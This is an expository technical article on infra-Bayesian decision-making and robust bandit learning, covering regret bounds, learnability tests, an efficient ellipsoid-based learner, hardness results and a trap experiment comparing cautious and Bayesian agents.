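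The alternative, as in the infra-Bayesian treatment of the urn, is to give each hypothesis $i$ an ordinary probability $\zeta_i$ and average the worst-case values $V_i(a)$ of each action $a$. Merging the hypotheses into one set takes the lowest of those values instead:

$$V_{\text{average}}(a) = \sum_i \zeta_i\, V_i(a) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{merged}}(a) = \min_i V_i(a)$$

Suppose one hypothesis guarantees 0.6 for the first of two actions and 0.5 for the second. A second hypothesis allows anything to happen, so it guarantees 0 for both. If the agent merges the hypotheses, both actions are worth 0 and it has no reason to prefer either. If it averages their guarantees, with a probability of 0.9 on the second hypothesis, the actions are worth 0.06 and 0.05, and it picks the first action.

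A hypothesis that gives every action the same worst-case value $c$ adds the same amount, $\zeta_i c$, to every action's total, so it doesn't affect which action the agent prefers, however probable it is. An agent can therefore be almost certain that it doesn't understand its environment and still act sensibly on the hypotheses that give its actions different worst-case values.

Only exactly neutral hypotheses can be ignored when comparing actions. If the hypothesis with weight 0.9 guaranteed 0.02 for the second action instead of 0, the totals would be 0.06 for the first action and 0.068 for the second, and the agent would switch to the second.

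### The robust bandit game

A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice between options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. In the *stochastic* version, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards that the learner doesn't know. Kosoy replaced that distribution with an unknown credal set. The 2024 thesis calls these problems imprecise bandits, and later papers call them robust bandits.

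Before play starts, an adversary picks a true hypothesis $h^*$ from a class $H$ that the learner knows. A hypothesis assigns a credal set $h(x)$ of outcome distributions to each arm $x$. On every round:

1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in $h^*(x_t)$.
3. The learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution and receives the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$.

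The adversary can take the whole history into account, and it moves after seeing the learner's arm. The learner knows the reward function but never learns $h^*$ directly. The worst-case value of an arm, the value of a hypothesis and the regret over $T$ rounds are

$$v_h(x) = \min_{P \in h(x)} E_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)], \qquad V_h = \max_x v_h(x), \qquad R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big]$$

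The learner therefore competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but can't foresee what the adversary will do.

One of Kosoy's examples is a doctor who sets the doses of several medicines each month for a patient with three possible symptoms. Studies have shown how the doses affect the chance of symptom A, apart from some unknown numbers that depend on the patient, and how the chance of symptom C depends on the doses and the other two symptoms. Symptom B depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands. A hypothesis fixes the patient's unknown numbers and leaves B open. The doctor can learn those numbers, and the benchmark is the best treatment assuming B behaves as badly as it can.

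Standard bandit theories don't fit this problem. Stochastic bandit theory requires a fixed distribution for B, which isn't given here. Adversarial bandit theory allows rewards to change arbitrarily from round to round and compares the agent's performance with that of the best fixed arm in hindsight. But with infinitely many arms, it requires each round's reward to vary smoothly or linearly with the arm. That may not hold here, because a small change in dose might affect symptom B abruptly.

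The robust benchmark is easier to meet than the best arm in hindsight. In the experiment with two unpredictable arms, an agent that always pulls the second arm has no regret by Kosoy's definition, because it gets at least the 0.4 that the hypothesis guarantees. But if the first arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 per step on average compared with always pulling the first. Appel and Kosoy justify the easier benchmark by citing a family of robust decision processes in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

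### Learning linear constraints

With infinitely many arms, a learner can't achieve low regret against an arbitrary class of hypotheses, so Kosoy studied hypotheses with a linear structure. Each hypothesis restricts the *average* outcome of an arm to a flat slice through the space of possible outcomes. In the traffic-light example, the slice contains every split of trips between the beach and the cinema that has the right expected total.

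Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data. It picks the one with the highest value $V_h$ and plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set, then picks again. This is a version of *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, a standard principle for bandits. The learner either gets the reward it hoped for or finds out that the hypothesis is wrong.

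The regret of this algorithm grows as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Running a hundred times as many rounds reduces that average to about a tenth. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ for the class as a whole, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which other researchers had already proved this limit. For classes whose hypotheses are separated by a positive gap, which Kosoy defines through the distance between their allowed outcomes, regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

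The constant in front of $\sqrt{T}$ depends on the number of unknown parameters and on the angle at which the slice meets the edge of the outcome space. For example, the outcome space could be a disc of radius 1 and the slice a line. A line that just touches the disc allows one outcome, but if we move it inwards by 0.01, it allows a segment of length 0.28. A tiny error in the learner's estimate of the line can therefore produce a large error in the worst case. Kosoy proves that any bound of this form must depend on the angle.

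The restriction to flat slices excludes some natural vague hypotheses, such as that an average is *at least* some amount, where the allowed outcomes fill one side of a boundary. These hypotheses are much harder to learn than equations. Kosoy constructs problems that approach this case and in which regret grows at least as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$ for arms in $D$ dimensions. The exponent is 0.8 for $D = 11$ and 0.98 for $D = 101$, which is close to not learning at all.

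### Which classes can be learned?

Appel and Kosoy give a more general test for whether a class of hypotheses is learnable, meaning that some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times $T^q$ for some $q < 1$, whichever hypothesis is true. Their test adapts the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and co-authors introduced for ordinary hypotheses. A good learner should choose arms that either earn a high reward or help it distinguish between hypotheses, and the coefficient measures how hard the class makes this.

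Suppose the learner has an estimate $\bar h$ of how the environment behaves and picks arms at random from a distribution $p$. The coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(H, \bar h) = \min_{p}\,\max_{\mu}\ \Big\{\,E\big[V_h - v_{\bar h}(x)\big]\ :\ E\big[D^2(\bar h(x) \to h(x))\big] \leq \varepsilon^2\,\Big\}$$

where $x$ comes from $p$, and $\mu$ spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the hypotheses $h$. $D$ is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The maximum looks for hypotheses that the learner can hardly distinguish from its estimate but that promise much more reward than it expects to get. The number $\varepsilon$ says how close counts as hard to distinguish.

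The arrow in $D(\bar h(x) \to h(x))$ marks a change from the original theory. The distance is 0 whenever $h$ allows every distribution in the estimate. For example, an estimate that an arm pays exactly 0.8 is compatible with the hypothesis that the arm pays at least 0.7, and no amount of data that fits the estimate could count against that hypothesis.

The test uses the coefficient's largest value over all estimates. If this value shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$, and the learner has a sufficiently accurate prediction method, the class is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every positive power, no algorithm can learn the class. The test determines the growth rate of regret less precisely. For example, if the coefficient shrinks as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the upper bound on regret is about $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is about $T^{1/2}$, even if we ignore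 the contribution of prediction error.

Predictions need care when hypotheses are imprecise. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but always too high.

Appel and Kosoy solve this with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's predictions stray from what that hypothesis allows, and a separate pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can hold more than that total, so none can profit indefinitely, and both kinds of error must stay small. For finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, the accumulated prediction error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

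With these tools, Appel and Kosoy improved the linear bandit bound so that it grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of unknown parameters. They also proved that, for robust decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of length $H$, regret over $T$ episodes grows at most as $\sqrt{H^2 S^3 A\, T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. But the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its dependence on $T$.

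### An efficient learner

A regret bound covers the number of rounds a learner needs but not the computation time between them. The original motive for imprecise hypotheses was that the world is too complex to compute, so an agent that adopts them for this reason can't rely on an algorithm that is also too complex to compute.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the first case with an efficient learner. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the arm $x$ to the average outcome $m$. For each arm, these equations cut a slice through the outcome ball, and the slice must stay a known margin away from being tangent to the ball. The learner then achieves $\sqrt{T}$ regret over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, in computing time polynomial in $T$ and the size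 of the problem.

The algorithm represents an arm and an outcome together as one vector, $w(x, y) = (1, x, y)$. Under the true hypothesis, the vectors $w(x, m)$ lie in some linear subspace $\mathcal{L}$, which the learner has to discover. It records what it has found so far as an ellipsoid

$$E_V = \{\,w : w^{\mathsf T} V^{-1} w \leq 1\,\}$$

that starts as a tiny ball and grows. A simple version works in blocks of $n$ rounds.

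1. For each arm $x$, the learner treats the outcomes $y$ with $w(x,y)$ inside the ellipsoid as the possible averages.
2. If some arm has no such outcome, the learner plays that arm to learn about it. Otherwise, it plays the arm with the highest worst-case reward over the outcomes it considers possible.
3. It plays the same arm for the whole block and averages the outcomes to get $\bar y$. Averaging reduces the noise to about $1/\sqrt{n}$.
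4. If $\bar w = w(x, \bar y)$ lies outside the ellipsoid, it replaces $V$ by $V + \bar w \bar w^{\mathsf T}$, which stretches the ellipsoid in the new direction. Otherwise, it leaves $V$ alone.

The early ellipsoids leave out many outcomes that the adversary could produce, so the worst cases in step 2 are too hopeful. If a block confirms the hope, the learner has earned nearly as much as the benchmark. If it doesn't, the learner may have lost up to a constant amount on each of the $n$ rounds, but it has found a new direction. Every stretch at least doubles the determinant of $V$, so there can be only about $\log n$ of them. The total regret is roughly

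$$n \log n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is smallest, ignoring the logarithm, when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, that means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of the order of 10,000.

The learner may never discover all of $\mathcal{L}$. If the city's residents always go to the beach, the learner won't find out that they could have gone to the cinema instead. This doesn't hurt its performance, because it only has to do well against what the adversary actually does.

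To get from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$, the learner stops treating outcomes outside the ellipsoid as impossible and penalises them instead. It picks the arm that maximises

$$\min_{y}\ \big[\,r(x,y) + \lambda\, w(x,y)^{\mathsf T} V^{-1} w(x,y)\,\big]$$

with $\lambda$ about $\sqrt{T}$. It recalculates $\bar y$ after every round and ends the block as soon as $n\,\bar w^{\mathsf T} V^{-1} \bar w$ reaches 1, where $n$ is now the number of rounds played so far in the block. A badly chosen arm can then reveal itself after a few rounds instead of 10,000. Each block costs about $\lambda$ and each round about $1/\lambda$ on top, so the total is about $\lambda \log T + T/\lambda$, or $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak say that they proved most of the $T^{2/3}$ result themselves and that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the improvement from their notes.

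Choosing the arm is the hard computation, because the learner must find the arm that maximises a quantity that is itself a minimum over outcomes. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation with a quadratic objective and a few quadratic constraints. An existing algorithm solves such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

### Small changes that make it intractable

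Kosoy and Pathak also prove that modest generalisations are NP-hard.

| Change to the efficient case | Result |
|---|---|
| outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard |
| arms form a simplex | efficient, because the corners are all the arms the learner needs |
| arms form a general polytope | NP-hard |
| the constraints become trilinear | NP-hard |

A *simplex* is the shape formed by all the probability distributions over a finite list of results. The NP-hardness result in the first row therefore applies to the most familiar imprecise hypotheses, including those about the colour of a ball or the doctor's three symptoms. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem, so an urn with three colours is still easy, but a doctor with thirty symptoms would face about a billion possible combinations.

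In each of the hard cases, finding the best arm for a *known* hypothesis is already difficult. Kosoy and Pathak give another example in which planning is easy but learning is still hard, so access to a fast planner does not always solve the problem.

### A trap behind the better arm

Aryal and colleagues tested learning directly with a second pair of arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying arm is also a trap that occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents give the risky world a prior probability. Regret here is how far an agent's reward falls short of what the best policy would earn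 if the true world were known.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

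A greedy agent always picks the arm that currently looks best. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on it. With the wrong prior, Thompson sampling barely helped, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

The figures fit runs of 100 steps in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Such a pull then has an expected reward of −9.3, compared with 0.3 for the other arm, so it adds 9.6 to expected regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in risky worlds is exactly 9.6, equivalent to one such pull. In safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the agent learned which arm gave the higher reward and used this knowledge to avoid it, playing the worse arm in 99 of the 100 steps.

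The experiment shows that the agent can combine ordinary learning with Knightian uncertainty, and that its caution doesn't depend on a prior for the risky world. It doesn't show that the agent learns better than a Bayesian, because a greedy Bayesian with the right prior gets the same results in risky worlds. The prior doesn't have to be very accurate. If $\alpha$ is the probability of a risky world, the higher-reward arm has an expected value of $0.7 - 10\alpha$, which falls below 0.3 once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.04, so a greedy Bayesian that knew which arm was which would avoid the trap with any prior above 4%. The greedy Bayesian's bad result comes from using a prior of 1% when the true share of risky worlds is 99%.

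The design also gives every agent a correct description of both kinds of world, including the trap. It therefore tests what happens when a prior is wrong, but not what happens when the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses. The latter problem was the main reason to want imprecise hypotheses.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. This difference quantifies the charge of pessimism. A Bayesian agent that always pulled the trapped arm would lose 960 in a risky world, but only one world in a hundred is risky, so this would add only 9.6 to its average loss.

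Much of this pessimism comes from merging the safe and risky worlds into one set. The trap can only make things worse, so the worst case is always the risky world, and no run of good results changes that. Kosoy's bandit algorithm assumes the worst about what the adversary will do within a hypothesis, but the best about which hypothesis is true. If "safe" and "risky" were separate hypotheses, it would favour the safe one, because the reward there is 0.7 a step instead of 0.3, and would pull the arm with the higher reward until it hit the trap.

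Judged by regret, that is a reasonable gamble over a long run. The learner loses about 1,000 once if it finds the trap, but in a safe world it gains 0.4 a step by playing the better arm, which adds up to 1,000 after 2,500 steps. Over 100 steps it would gain only 40, so the gamble is terrible. If the catastrophe ended the game, the gamble would be terrible over any number of steps, so low regret is a sensible goal only if the learner can recover from its mistakes.

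Appel and Kosoy also answer the charge by pointing out that several hypotheses can be true at once, some vaguer than others. An algorithm with low regret against all of them must do about as well as the best guarantee given by any true hypothesis. In the example of the two arms with unpredictable chances, we can add the hypothesis that the first arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 on every step. If that is true, a low-regret learner must end up with an average reward of about 0.7, although the vaguer hypothesis, which is also true, guarantees only 0.4. The learner can therefore exploit a favourable environment, but only if one of its hypotheses describes what makes the environment favourable.

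Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that best-case reasoning might serve as well as worst-case reasoning. Best-case reasoning is also dynamically consistent, because the proof treats each a-measure separately and still works if we replace the minimum over a-measures with a maximum. In the urn game that pays 1 on yellow, a best-case agent would value red at 1 and black at 2/3, both before and after the announcement, so it would keep to its plan to bet on red.

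Kosoy replies that worst-case reasoning provides guarantees. If the true distribution is in the credal set, the lower expectation is the largest expected payoff that can be guaranteed. The best-case agent's value of 1 for red is not a guarantee, since its chance of winning could be 1/3. If the benchmark in the repeated game were the best-case value of 1 per game, an owner who left out the yellow balls would make every strategy fall short by at least 1/3 per game. Regret would then grow in proportion to $T$ even for an agent that knew all the rules, so this benchmark could not support a theory of learning.

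This is a good argument against choosing by the best case, but it doesn't favor choosing by the worst case over other cautious rules. Minimax regret also guarantees a limit on the agent's shortfall, which someone who cares more about missed opportunities than about a minimum income may prefer.

In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Giacomo Lanzani (2025) makes an agent's caution depend on its experience. The agent has a prior over precise models and worries that all of them are wrong, but worries less if one of them explains the data well. With the two unpredictable arms, it could come to trust a model in which the first arm gives a reward with probability 0.7, and switch to that arm after enough good results, which the agent that Aryal and colleagues built would never do. Lanzani's approach suits an environment whose past behaviour predicts its future behaviour, but always assuming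 the worst case is safer against an adversary that behaves well until the agent becomes less cautious.
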